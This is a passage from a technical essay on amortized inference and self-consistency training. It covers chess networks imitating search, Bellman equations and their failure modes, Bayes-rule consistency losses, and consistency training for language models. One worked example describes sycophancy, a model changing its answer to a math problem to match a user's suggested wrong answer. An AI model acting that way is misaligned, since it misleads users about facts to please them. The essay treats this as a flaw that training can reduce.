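Ruoss and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between programs, which differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they receive. Comparing Leela with and without search avoids most of these problems, although the version with search also uses the policy network. Playing without search isn't always faster. Leela's value network took as long as the full search because it evaluated the legal moves one after another.

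A network can also choose a move in a single pass if it learns to output the move directly. Ruoss and colleagues trained a small network to copy Stockfish's best move, but given the same amount of data, it was about 250 rating points weaker than networks that predicted the chances of winning. They suspected that the best move alone carried too little information, and that training on a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap.

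Results from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) make this look plausible. The team trained a 191-million-parameter network on games that Leela had played against itself with search. The training targets were the shares of search effort that Leela had given to each move. In a tournament modeled on the earlier one, with the rating of Ruoss and colleagues' largest network fixed at 2299, the new network was rated 2374 using one pass per move. It needed 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per decision, compared with 427 billion for the older network. When it evaluated every legal move instead, its rating rose to 2466. Its architecture was also better suited to a chessboard, so the training targets don't explain the whole improvement.

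Search remains useful even with better amortization. Monroe and colleagues also put their network into the full Leela program, which uses search, and its rating rose by more than 100 points. But a good network can sometimes match a weaker network that searches. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that search raised ChessLFM's rating by about 310 points while making each move take 30 times as long, and that two search-free networks still outperformed it by 50 to 70 points. These ratings call for caution, because the same paper rates Ruoss and colleagues' 136-million-parameter network at 2584 against Stockfish and their 270-million-parameter one at 2505, the reverse of the original order.

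### How many decisions repay the labels

The earlier break-even formula shows how much use the network needs before its training pays off. Stockfish evaluates about 30 moves to make one decision, so the 15.3 billion labels took as much work as

15.3 billion / 30 = 510 million

decisions by Stockfish itself. This is close to the 530 million positions in the dataset because labelling a position takes the same work as choosing a move in it.

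Including the network's running time changes the answer only slightly. Stockfish took about 765 million seconds to compute the labels, or over 8,800 days on one processor. It takes 1.525 seconds per decision and the network takes 0.057, so the time saved equals the labeling time after 765 million / (1.525 − 0.057), or about 520 million decisions. At forty decisions per game, that is 13 million games. A network might play that many on a large chess site, but never for a single player. The calculation also leaves out the computation used to train the network, which ran on 128 specialized processors.

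Someone who has used the network for 520 million decisions still has a weaker player than Stockfish, which supplied the labels. The network is 412 Elo points lower in the tournament, so Stockfish should score about 91% against it. Amortization saves money here only for someone who doesn't need Stockfish's full strength.

### Winning positions without a plan

The network also has trouble finishing games it has almost won. Ruoss and colleagues give an example from a game between their 9-million-parameter network and a human rated 2145. One knight check would have forced checkmate in three moves, but the network played a different one that forced it in five. Both moves win, but on its next turn the network might start a third winning plan, and then a fourth. It sometimes drew or even lost games in which its position was overwhelming.

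One cause is the labels. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score. Ruoss and colleagues converted all of these to a 100% chance of winning, so a checkmate in three and a checkmate in five got the same label. In very strong positions, other moves could also end up in the top bin. Tiny errors in the network's predictions then decided which winning move it played.

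The other cause is that the network has no memory of its own moves. Its input describes the current position and almost nothing about how the game reached it, so the network can't identify the plan it started on the previous turn. It also can't detect when a move would bring about a position for the third time, which allows a draw. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that sets the predicted chance of winning to 50% for any such move, but the network still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into the repetition.

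Delay is dangerous because every extra move is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the chance of throwing away the win is 1% on each move. A player who needs five moves fails about 5% of the time, while one who wanders for fifty moves fails about 39% of the time.

Better generalization would not solve this problem. Even a network that reproduces every label perfectly can reach a position where it can move a rook back and forth without endangering the win. Each rook move is correctly labeled 100%, because a player who plays well afterwards will still win. But a policy that chooses arbitrarily among moves with equal labels doesn't reliably play well afterwards, so the game may never end in checkmate. Its choices are consistent as preferences, since it is indifferent between winning moves, and fail only as steps in a plan.

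Different labels could make the policy progress toward checkmate. Suppose a checkmate in k moves had the label 0.99^k, so that a checkmate in three moves was labeled 0.970 and a checkmate in five moves 0.951. A player that always chose the move with the highest label would get one move closer to checkmate each turn, even without memory. Adding memory but keeping the old labels would not have this effect, because continuing a plan and switching to another winning plan would still have equal labels.

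Under the new labels, however, a certain win in twenty moves would be worth 0.818, less than a position with a 90% chance of winning and no forced checkmate. Replacing 0.99 with 0.999 mostly avoids this, but then the labels for wins in three and five moves are only 0.2 percentage points apart. Each of the network's bins is about 0.8 points wide, so the network would have to distinguish values about a quarter of a bin apart.

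Ruoss and colleagues chose a fix that uses search. If the network rates all five of its best moves above 99%, the program uses Stockfish to confirm that they are winning, then plays the one Stockfish ranks highest. They added this fix for games against humans and bots, so the Lichess ratings appear to include some help from Stockfish in won positions. Someone who saw only the ratings would not know that the program relied on direct optimization for the commitment the network lacked.

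Some indecision can be fixed without search. Miłosz and colleagues describe an endgame in which only one of 24 legal moves gives immediate checkmate. The network from *Chessformer* gave this move a probability of 68.7% and gave 26.6% to a check that doesn't end the game. In training games, the program picks moves at random according to these probabilities, so it would often have missed the checkmate. Miłosz and colleagues therefore raised each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaled the results to add up to one, where τ is the network's uncertainty about who will win. In this position τ was 0.008, and the probability of checkmate rose to almost 100%. The method works here because the network already ranked the right move first. It provides no basis for preferring one winning plan when the training labels treat them all as equal.

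### Accurate moves and strong games

In another experiment by Miłosz and colleagues, further training made the network's single choices more accurate but its results over whole games worse. They trained the same network for 2,000 more steps on the solutions to chess puzzles. On new puzzles its accuracy rose from 93.85% to 96.80%, and on the hardest ones from 60.0% to 68.0%. But its rating fell by 258 points, and in 1,000 games against the original network, the retrained network won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

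They attribute the fall to the training positions, which came from a fixed collection of puzzles rather than the network's own games. A puzzle is a position where something decisive is available, but most positions in a game are quieter, and weak moves there outweighed the gain in tactical skill. When they trained the network on games against itself for the same number of steps, the best versions improved on puzzles by about one percentage point and gained up to 17 rating points. The comparison is not exact, because this method also learned from estimated results instead of given solutions. Still, it shows that training can improve accuracy on the choices it samples while making the whole sequence of choices worse.

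Long sequences are also harder because every move has to be right. The original network solved 99.9% of checkmates in one move, 77.2% of those in four and 58.0% of those in five. If the five moves were equally difficult and errors were independent, a 58% success rate would mean about 90% accuracy on each move.

Not every failure of this kind comes from the training targets. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the Leela network in which Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead. They worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favored the winning move but the network finally chose a different one, even though the internal signs of look-ahead were still present. In 68.3% of these cases, the final choice was a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues altered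 the network's internal values to counter a tendency toward safe play, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

Playing safe moves is a sensible habit in most positions, but not when a sacrifice wins by force. Miłosz and colleagues take these overrides as a sign that imitating a search is a poor target for a network that will play without one. But Sandmann and colleagues checked what the target would have been and found that it put nearly all its weight on the winning move. So in these puzzles the target was right and the network failed to learn it. The network that couldn't finish its games, by contrast, had learned targets that didn't distinguish between winning plans.

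In 97.0% of the lost solutions, the Leela network's value output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move selected by its policy output. Training had fitted the policy output to the results of the search and the value output to the results of games, without requiring the two to agree.

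## Bellman equations and other self-consistency targets

Training can make two outputs of a network, such as Leela's policy and value outputs, consistent with each other by computing the target for one from the other. A training target computed from the model's own other outputs is a *self-consistency target*. Premise 3 is that satisfying many such local relations makes the whole coherent, which is easiest to check in a table of stored values.

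### Local equations that fix a whole table

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* (Wentworth, 2024) begins with a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. The program stores every result in a table, or cache, so that it never computes the same number twice. If a fault changes one entry so that three consecutive entries read 3, 5 and 11, those three are enough to show the error, because 3 + 5 is 8. Wentworth calls a cache coherent when every small group of entries satisfies the relation it should. If the first two entries are 1 and each later entry is the sum of the two before it, the whole table must be right.

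However, a single broken equation can make every later entry wrong. If the program carries on from the wrong entry, the table continues 16, 27, 43 instead of 13, 21, 34, even though all the later equations hold. Ten places after the fault, the entry is 1,254 instead of 987.

Wentworth's second example is a game of ten turns. The player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and applies one of four operations on each turn:

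- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone
- add 2
- subtract 1
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1

An operation that would take the number out of range does nothing. Only the final number earns points, and a list gives the score for each number.

There are over a million sequences of ten operations, so trying them all from each starting number is slow. A table is much cheaper. Its entry V(n, t) is the best final score a player can reach from the number n at time t. The last column copies the list of scores, and every other entry satisfies an equation such as

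V(23, 5) = max{V(23, 6), V(25, 6), V(22, 6), V(70, 6)},

because one operation can turn 23 into 25, 22 or 70, or leave it at 23. Filling in the table backwards from the last column takes 1,000 of these equations. After that, the player only has to compare four entries per turn to get the best possible final score from any starting number. The planning is finished before the game begins, and equations that involve at most five entries each guarantee the result over all ten turns.

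### What the equations rule out

The list of scores affects only the last column. The equations for earlier turns depend only on which numbers each operation can reach, so they are the same for any list. Wentworth concludes that a system's values can be tested for coherence without knowing its goal. If the values don't satisfy the equations, he says, the system doesn't maximize any utility function over final outcomes.

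This claim is slightly too strong. Doubling every entry for time 6 breaks the equations but changes none of the player's choices, because the player only compares entries for the same time. Wentworth avoids the problem later in the essay by asking whether a policy's choices fit any coherent table.

No table of values fits cyclic choices, such as always trading a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie, unless the policy may choose freely between options of equal value. In that case, a table that values all three equally fits. But with enough cycles of this kind, the only table that fits gives everything the same value.

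Wentworth accepts the objection that some utility function fits any behavior if the function can score whole histories or single steps. By that standard, even a rock is coherent. Similarly, if each step in the number game also earned points equal to the entry it starts from minus the entry it leads to, every table would satisfy its equations, however corrupt it was. He therefore applies the test only to goals about outcomes far in the future, where the equations do restrict the values.

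The restriction excludes some sensible agents. A reader's comment under the essay describes Bob, who wants to get out of debt but also wants to act with honor and integrity along the way. His choices might not fit any utility function over final outcomes, even though he is not confused.

Another reader points out that the equations only restrict behavior where paths meet. In the number game, adding 2 to 23 and then subtracting 1 gives 24, and so does subtracting 1 and then adding 2. If only one path led to each situation, one could give final situations higher scores the less often their paths departed from the policy. Following the policy would then always be best, so every policy would satisfy the equations.

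Language models are in this position if a situation is defined as the whole text so far. A model that adds one word at a time can produce a given text in only one way, so every language model would count as coherent. A model can fail a coherence test only if the test treats some different texts as the same outcome, such as two conversations that end in the same purchase.

### The Bellman equation

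The equations of the number game are a simple case of the *Bellman equation*. In general, an action can earn a reward immediately, and its result may be uncertain. The value of a state s then satisfies

V(s) = max_a [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E averages over the possible next states. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In the number game γ is 1, and there is no reward until the end.

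A program that doesn't know the rules can learn the values from experience. The standard method, Q-learning, estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step it makes a *temporal-difference update*,

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α sets the size of the change. Suppose the current estimate is 5, the action earns 1, the best estimate in the next state is 6, and γ is 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and with α = 0.1 the estimate moves from 5 to 5.14. The 6 in this target is itself an estimate, and early in training it may be a bad one.

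Repeated updates still reach the right values in a table, because the discount shrinks the errors. Suppose no entry is off by more than e. A *backup* replaces an entry with its target, which is a correct reward plus γ times the largest of several estimates. Each estimate is off by at most e, so their maximum is too, and the new entry is off by at most γe. After k backups of the whole table, the largest error is at most γ^k·e. With γ = 0.99, about 460 backups reduce it to at most 1% of its original size.

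These full backups require knowing the rewards and the probabilities of each next state. Q-learning instead updates from single observed steps. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) note in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* that it also converges to the right values if each pair of state and action has its own table entry and the program explores enough.

### Small residuals and large errors

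Wentworth expected his argument to survive if the equations held only approximately, but he did not work out how much error would remain. The *Bellman residual* at a state is the amount by which the learned values miss the equation there. If no residual is larger than ε, the error at any state is at most ε plus γ times the largest error at the next states. The largest error e therefore satisfies e ≤ ε + γe, which gives

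e ≤ ε / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a Bellman residual of 0.01 allows a value error as large as 1. The error reaches this limit when every value is 1 too high. The left side of the equation is then 1 too high and the right side is 0.99 too high, so the residual is 0.01.

The residual alone is a poor guide to the size of the error. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues showed in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) that, for the values of a fixed policy, an average residual of 1 is compatible with an average error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. The error is smallest when successive values are wrong in opposite directions, because the mistakes then add up in the residual.

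If every value is too high by the same amount, the agent's choices don't change, but other errors can reverse a choice. Suppose an agent chooses between two jobs that last forever, one paying 0.01 per step and the other 0.02. With γ = 0.99, the first is worth 1 and the second is worth 2. A table with these two values swapped violates the Bellman equation by only 0.01 for each job, but an agent that uses it takes the worse job and earns half as much as it could.

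So premise 3 is true of a table whose equations all hold exactly. When they hold only approximately, the guarantee weakens as the agent plans further ahead. At γ = 0.999, the residuals must be ten times smaller than at γ = 0.99 to give the same limit on the error.

### When states share weights

Chess has far too many positions to store their values in a table, so a network has to compute them. The network uses the same weights for every position, so an update that corrects the value of one position changes the values of others. This can make the updates diverge even in a tiny example.

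A network with a single weight w gives one state the value w and a second state the value 2w. The first state leads to the second, the second ends the episode, and there are no rewards, so both values should be 0, which they are when w = 0. But an update on the first state moves w toward γ × 2w, which is 1.98w when γ is 0.99. With α = 0.1, each such update multiplies w by 1.098. If w starts at 1, it passes 100 after 50 updates.

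The growth occurs because the states share a weight, the target comes from the network's own estimate, and training updates the first state without updating the second. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call this combination the *deadly triad*: function approximation, targets built on estimates, and training on steps in different proportions from those the policy would produce. Removing any one of them stops the growth here. If each state had its own entry, the first value would settle at 0.99 times the second. If the target were the reward the agent goes on to collect, w would shrink to 0. If training updated the second state as often as the first, the second state's target of 0 would lower w by more than the first state's updates raised it.

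Leemon Baird published a similar example in 1995, with a few more states and weights. Its rewards are all zero and some setting of the weights gives every state the correct value, but the weights grow without limit. Large networks don't always diverge like this. Lu and colleagues credit deep Q-learning's successes partly to added techniques such as replaying stored experience, though in 2018 they still considered deep Q-learning far from robust.

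### Satisfying the equation on incomplete data

Updates can converge to the wrong values. Take the same two states, now with separate entries, and suppose the data contain only the step from the first to the second. The values 99 and 100 satisfy the equation for that step, since 99 = 0 + 0.99 × 100, and so does any other pair in the same ratio, but both values should be 0. The data don't provide the equation for the second state, which would tie the values to real rewards as the last column does in the number game. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that values can satisfy every equation in the data and still be wrong whenever the data omit a step that the policy might later take.

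They used five simulated robots to test how much it matters. For each robot, they collected data from a fully trained policy and from noisier versions of it. They then used two methods to train networks to predict the original policy's future rewards. *Bellman residual minimization* changes the values on both sides of the Bellman equation to make the residual smaller. *Fitted Q-evaluation* trains the network to match targets computed from a frozen copy of it, and updates the copy at intervals.

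The results for two of the robots are below. A noise level of 0.5 means the robot took a random action half the time and had noise added to its other actions. The residuals are mean squares, and the value errors are fractions of the average true value.

| Robot and data | Residual minimization: residual | Residual minimization: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: residual | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
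|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, no noise | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, no noise | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisiest humanoid data, residual minimization produced a Bellman residual almost 7,000 times smaller than fitted Q-evaluation did, but its value error was six times larger. Choosing between the networks by Bellman residual would therefore have selected the less accurate one.

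Fujimoto and colleagues explain that residual minimization can reduce the residual by changing the value of the next state, which may never be checked against the data. Fitted Q-evaluation can't adjust its targets this way, but they still depend on the network's values for actions missing from the data, so the network has to generalize well *during* training, before it has learned much. A network therefore learns the right values from local relations only if it already gives reasonable values for the states and actions used to compute its targets, so premise 3 depends partly on premise 4.

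The residual is still useful in one setting, when the data comes from the policy itself. There, among networks trained by the same method, those with lower residuals had lower value errors. The theory predicts a connection in this setting because the error at a state depends on the residuals at the states the policy visits afterwards.

### Choices that no single policy can make

Lu and colleagues describe a different problem, which they call *delusional bias* and which more data doesn't solve. Q-learning computes each target separately, assuming the best action in the next state. But the policy has to make all these choices with one set of weights, and there may be no set that produces them all.

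Their example has four states in a row, and the agent starts in the first. In each state, it can stop or go on. Going on from state 4 earns 2 and ends the episode. Stopping in state 1 earns 0.3 and usually ends the episode, but with probability 0.1 it moves the agent to state 4. Nothing else earns a reward, and there is no discounting. The best plan is to go on every time, which earns 2.

The learner has only two weights, u and v, from which it computes the values as follows.

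| State | Value of stopping | Value of going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | v | 0.8u |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8u |
| 3 | 0 | −u |
| 4 | v | −u |

The agent goes on from state 2 only if u is positive, and from state 3 only if u is negative, so it can't carry out the best plan. The best it can do is stop in state 1 and go on if it lands in state 4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average. The weights u = −2 and v = 0.5 produce this policy and even give the correct values for its two choices: stopping in state 1 is worth 0.5, and going on from state 4 is worth 2.

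Q-learning moves away from these weights. At these weights, the value of going on from state 2 is 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6. The target for that value is the best value in state 3, which is 2, so the update raises u. But the agent would go on from state 2 only if u were positive, and state 3 has a high value only when u is negative, so each increase in u lowers the target.

Lu and colleagues calculated that if the agent takes random actions half the time during training, the weights settle at about u = −0.235 and v = 0.279. In state 4, stopping then has a value of 0.279 and going on 0.235, so the trained agent stops one step before a reward of 2. Its average reward is 0.3, but it could have been 0.5.

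Each target is individually reasonable, because an agent that could choose freely in every state would earn 2 from state 2. Combining them causes the error, much as probability tables can agree on every pair of variables and still fit no joint distribution. When Lu and colleagues left out the conflicting backups, Q-learning found the best available policy, so the learner's limited capacity alone does not explain the loss.

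The same bias can have different effects. If training works backwards in batches from state 4 to state 1, the learner estimates the value of continuing from state 1 as 2, which no policy available to it can achieve. In another example, a learner trained to ignore all future rewards ends up with a better policy than one trained to count them fully, even when the policies are judged by total reward.

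Lu and colleagues argue that larger networks don't remove the problem, because any network of fixed size has some combination of choices it can't make. That is true, but it doesn't show how often such combinations matter. A learner with two weights encounters one almost immediately, whereas a large network may rarely encounter one on its training tasks.

Their remedy stores several values for each action, along with the weight settings under which each value holds. Going on from state 2 is worth 2 only if the agent also goes on from state 3. The algorithm discards that value because going on from state 2 requires a positive u and going on from state 3 requires a negative one. Lu and colleagues prove that this method finds the best policy the learner can express. But the algorithm must track which choices are compatible across the whole problem, which local equations were supposed to make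 unnecessary. A reviewer for the NIPS conference (2018) praised the paper but thought the algorithm too complex for immediate use on interesting problems.

Later work took two approaches to the problem. *ConQUR* (2020) aims to reduce the bias in deep Q-learning, where a single policy should be able to make all the choices behind a set of targets. *PC-PG* (2020) avoids backups and adjusts the policy directly to increase its reward. It is guaranteed to find a good policy in a constructed example where backup-based methods have no such guarantee, though the proof relies on a special property of the example's features.

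### Self-consistency in image generation

Image generators use self-consistency targets to save computation. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, each requiring at least one forward pass. *Consistency models* learn to jump from any point on this path to its end. The target for a noisy picture is the network's own output for a slightly less noisy picture on the same path, and when no noise is left, the output must equal the input. *Shortcut models* learn steps of several sizes. The target for a larger step is the result of two of the network's own steps at half the size, so doubling the step size seven times replaces 128 steps with one. Real pictures provide the targets for the smallest steps. As in the Fibonacci table, an error at one step size can carry over to all larger sizes.

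### Bayes' rule as a training target

Beliefs have a local relation of their own. Bayes' rule can be rearranged as

p(x) = p(z) p(x | z) / p(z | x),

where x is the observation and z the hidden quantity. The left side doesn't contain z, so the right side must be the same for every z. Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference*, replace the true posterior with the encoder's answer q(z | x) and train the encoder to make

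log p(z) + log p(x | z) − log q(z | x)

equal for all z. Their loss is the variance of this quantity over values of z drawn from the encoder's own answer. The average of the same quantity is the ELBO, so ordinary variational training raises the average and the new loss reduces the spread.

This loss detects the error that made an earlier encoder vulnerable to a Dutch book. The encoder gave a 0.7 probability of illness after two positive tests, when the correct probability was 0.8. If the patient is ill, the prior times the likelihood is 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.128, and dividing by 0.7 gives 0.183. If the patient is healthy, the product is 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032, and dividing by 0.3 gives 0.107. With the correct probability, both results would be 0.16, so we can detect the error without knowing whether the patient was ill.

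The loss compares each of the encoder's answers with the same prior and likelihoods, so answers that satisfy it exactly also agree with one another. It doesn't directly compare the answer after one test with the answer after two. Early in training, the encoder's answers are too poor for the loss to help, so Schmitt and colleagues recommend leaving it out at first and then phasing it in.

Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, prove that when the likelihood is known, only the true posterior brings the loss to zero. At zero loss, p(z) p(x | z) / q(z | x) equals some constant A for every z, so q(z | x) = p(z) p(x | z) / A. Since q must sum to 1 over z, A must be p(x), which makes q the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

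The proof fails if a second network has to learn the likelihood. The two networks can bring the loss to zero by giving each observation the same likelihood under every z and always returning the prior as the posterior. In the medical example, the system's probabilities would be coherent, but it would put the chance of illness at 0.2 whatever the tests showed. Training therefore also needs a loss tied to simulated cases with known answers. Losses that train language models to produce consistent answers have a similar problem.

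### Results outside the simulations

Encoders in science usually train on simulated data, for which the hidden quantities are known, and their estimates can be badly wrong when real data look different. The Bayes' rule loss doesn't need the true values of those quantities, so it can also use real observations. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem, estimating ten hidden numbers from noisy measurements. They trained the encoder on 1,024 simulated cases in which the hidden numbers were centered on 0, and added 32 unlabeled observations centered on 3.

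When trained on simulations alone, the encoder failed on observations centered on 2 or more, and its estimates lost nearly all their uncertainty. With the added loss, its estimates stayed close to the true posterior even for observations far beyond both sets of training data. Four unlabeled observations were enough for a clear improvement. But the observations had to differ somewhat from the simulated ones, and the results were weaker with 100 hidden numbers or a learned likelihood.

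Results were more mixed on real data, which were yearly air passenger numbers from 15 European countries to the United States. The encoder estimated how much each year's change in traffic depended on the previous change, household debt and national income. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues compared the encoder's posteriors with those from Stan, a program that does the full calculation separately for each country. The table gives the average distance between the two across the 15 countries, where 0 is a perfect match.

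| Quantity estimated | Simulations only | With 4 countries | With 8 countries | With all 15 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant term | 0.086 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| Effect of previous change | 0.161 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| Effect of household debt | 0.154 | 0.112 | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| Effect of national income | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.064 | 0.013 |

Training on eight countries reduced the distances by roughly half to two thirds, and they fell by about nine tenths only when training included all 15 countries in the test. Training on the test countries is legitimate because the loss uses no answers, but it is closer to solving each known case than to preparing for new ones. The encoder did better on new cases in a third study, which used a nerve cell model with seven hidden quantities. The added loss made its predictions less biased for almost all of 1,000 test recordings simulated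 outside the range of the labeled training data.

In *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, Kucharský, Mishra and Habermann (2025) found that the loss also made comparisons between competing models more reliable when the likelihood was available, even if the models fitted the data very badly. The best methods first estimated each model's hidden quantities and then derived the comparison from them. Networks that predicted the comparison directly did worse. Even a perfect comparison gives only what Bayes' rule implies for the models under consideration, all of which may be wrong.

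An encoder can also lose the consistency it learned on some data when it is then trained on other data. In *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026) trained an encoder on simulations and then applied the Bayes' rule loss to ten datasets in turn, nine of them real. After the last dataset, its answers across the datasets were worse than those of an encoder trained only on the simulations. The later updates had overwritten what it had learned from earlier datasets.

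Keeping a tenth of each earlier dataset and including it in later training largely solved the problem. Penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier datasets helped less, and did only slightly better than using simulations alone. The same pattern appeared when the air passenger data arrived one country at a time. But on a series of psychology experiments with similar accuracy and response times, the encoder forgot little even without these measures. Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner suggest that forgetting depends on how much the datasets differ from one another.

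## Training a model to agree with itself

Bayes' rule is only one of the relations that should hold among a model's answers. A language model that answers yes to "Is a daffodil a flower?" should also answer yes to "Is a daffodil mortal?", and its answer to an arithmetic problem shouldn't depend on what the user hopes to hear. Ordinary training scores each answer separately. *Consistency training* compares the model's answers and rewards it when they satisfy these relations. After training, the model answers each question without making these comparisons.

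### A score for groups of answers

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a general form for such training. Let x₁, …, xₙ be related inputs, and let yᵢ be an answer drawn at random from the model's distribution for xᵢ. A function φ scores the whole group, with higher scores for more consistent answers, and training tries to raise the average score

E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)].

In the simplest case, φ is 0 when the answers satisfy the required relation and −1 when they break it. The average of φ is then the negative of the probability that the answers break the relation.

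A model could maximize this average by giving the same useless answer to everything, so Pres and colleagues combine it with an ordinary training objective L, such as the likelihood of correct answers. Under a *hard constraint*, training maximizes L over only the weights that satisfy the relation. With a *penalty*, training maximizes L + λE[φ], where λ sets how much consistency counts relative to L. With a *projection*, training moves the model's distribution toward the closest one that satisfies the relation.

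An *invariance* is a relation in which some change to the input should leave the answer unchanged. For example, the user's opinion should not change the answer to a math problem, but sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, can make it do so. Suppose a model is asked for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, which is 6. It answers 6 with probability 0.9 if the user gives no opinion and 0.3 if the user suggests 8, and otherwise it answers 8. Its answers to the two prompts agree with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34, so the average score is −0.66.

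If the model learns to ignore the suggestion and answers 6 with probability 0.9 both times, the score rises to −0.18. The score stays below 0 because the model draws the two answers separately and they sometimes differ by chance, whereas a model that always answers 8 scores 0.

The daffodil questions are an example of *entailment*, and come from Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*. Let p be the probability that the model answers yes to the first question (flower) and q the probability that it answers yes to the second (mortal). Only a yes followed by a no breaks the rule that flowers are mortal. If the two answers are independent, this happens with probability p(1 − q), and the training loss is

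−log[1 − p(1 − q)].

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.4, the probability of a violation is 0.54 and the loss is 0.78. Raising q to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.09, but keeping q at 0.4 and lowering p to 0.1 reduces it to 0.06. The model would therefore get a slightly lower loss by no longer recognizing daffodils as flowers. Calanzone and colleagues prevent this by adding the known fact to the rule. The model then satisfies the rule only by answering yes to both questions, and the loss becomes −log(pq), which increases when p falls.

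### Symmetry and transitivity

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, tried losses of this kind on *textual inference*. The task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or is neutral toward it. For example, "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin". The first sentence must therefore contradict the third.

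Li and colleagues used BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. It scored about 90% on a standard test. They then examined triples of sentences where the model classified the first as entailing the second and the second as contradicting the third. In about 46% of these triples, it did not classify the first as contradicting the third.

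Li and colleagues trained the model on two relations, symmetry and transitivity. Symmetry requires that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. Its loss is |log c(P, H) − log c(H, P)|, where c(P, H) is the probability the model gives to "contradiction" for sentences P and H in that order. Transitivity consists of four rules about triples of sentences, including the one in the Berlin example. Neither relation's loss requires labels, so they could apply both to 100,000 unlabeled triples of image captions. They added these losses to the ordinary loss on labeled sentences and measured violations on a different set of 100,000 triples. The violation rates below include only cases where a rule applied.

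| Training | Symmetry violations | Transitivity violations | Accuracy on two labeled tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 59.7% | 15.2% | 90.3%, 84.0% |
| Symmetry on labeled sentences | 28.1% | 11.6% | 90.3%, 84.1% |
| Symmetry on captions too | 26.8% | 6.3% | 90.5%, 84.3% |
| Symmetry and transitivity | 25.5% | 4.2% | 90.2%, 84.2% |

Symmetry training alone cut transitivity violations by more than half, even though the model had not trained on any triples. This looks like transfer from one kind of relation to another. But the losses also changed how often the model gave each answer. After training on both relations, it answered "neutral" for 84% of caption pairs, up from 60%, and "contradiction" for 5%, down from 19%.

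A neutral answer satisfies some rules automatically. For example, if the first sentence is neutral toward the second, and the second entails the third, then the first can't contradict the third. Violations of this rule fell from 9.0% to 1.8%. The Berlin rule requires "contradiction", so "neutral" breaks it, and its violations fell only from 49.6% to 46.5%. Violations of the rule for chains of entailments also fell only slightly, from 16.0% to 15.1%. Training mostly reduced violations of the rules that a neutral answer satisfies, and made the other rules apply less often.

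Many of the new neutral answers may have been right, because the captions were random sentences on the same topic. Li and colleagues point out that unrelated sentences are far more common in the world than in the labeled tests, where the three answers are about equally frequent. But the captions had no labels, so we can't tell from the violation rates how much of the improvement came from better answers.

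Symmetry training also had less effect on transitivity as labeled data grew. When Li and colleagues applied the symmetry loss only to labeled sentences, transitivity violations were 9.1% with 1% of the labels and 11.6% with all of them. They attribute this partly to vocabulary differences between the labeled sentences and the captions, and conclude that training one relation might not always help another.

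### Facts and their consequences

Calanzone and colleagues tested whether a model would apply the same rules to new entities. They used a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, a set of facts about seven entities, and rules such as "if it is a bird, it can fly". They trained the model on facts that appeared in the "if" part of a rule, but not on facts that appeared only as conclusions. They then tested it on 85 entities that were not in the training data.

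After training, the model's answers satisfied 99% of the rules whose "if" part it accepted, up from 83% before. Its combined score for precision and recall on the withheld kind of fact rose from 0.90 to 0.98. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts did worse than no training, with 72% of rules satisfied. About 90% of the facts were false statements, and the model learned to answer no to almost everything. When both methods trained on three quarters of all the facts, including conclusions, both reached 98% and the consistency loss no longer had an advantage.

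Calanzone and colleagues also compared their model with ConCoRD, which involves no further training and runs a logical solver on a model's answers at each query. ConCoRD reached 91%, so here training once gave better results than running a solver for every question. The comparison gave training an advantage, though, because ConCoRD relied on a second network to predict how statements were related, whereas the trained model had learned from the actual rules.

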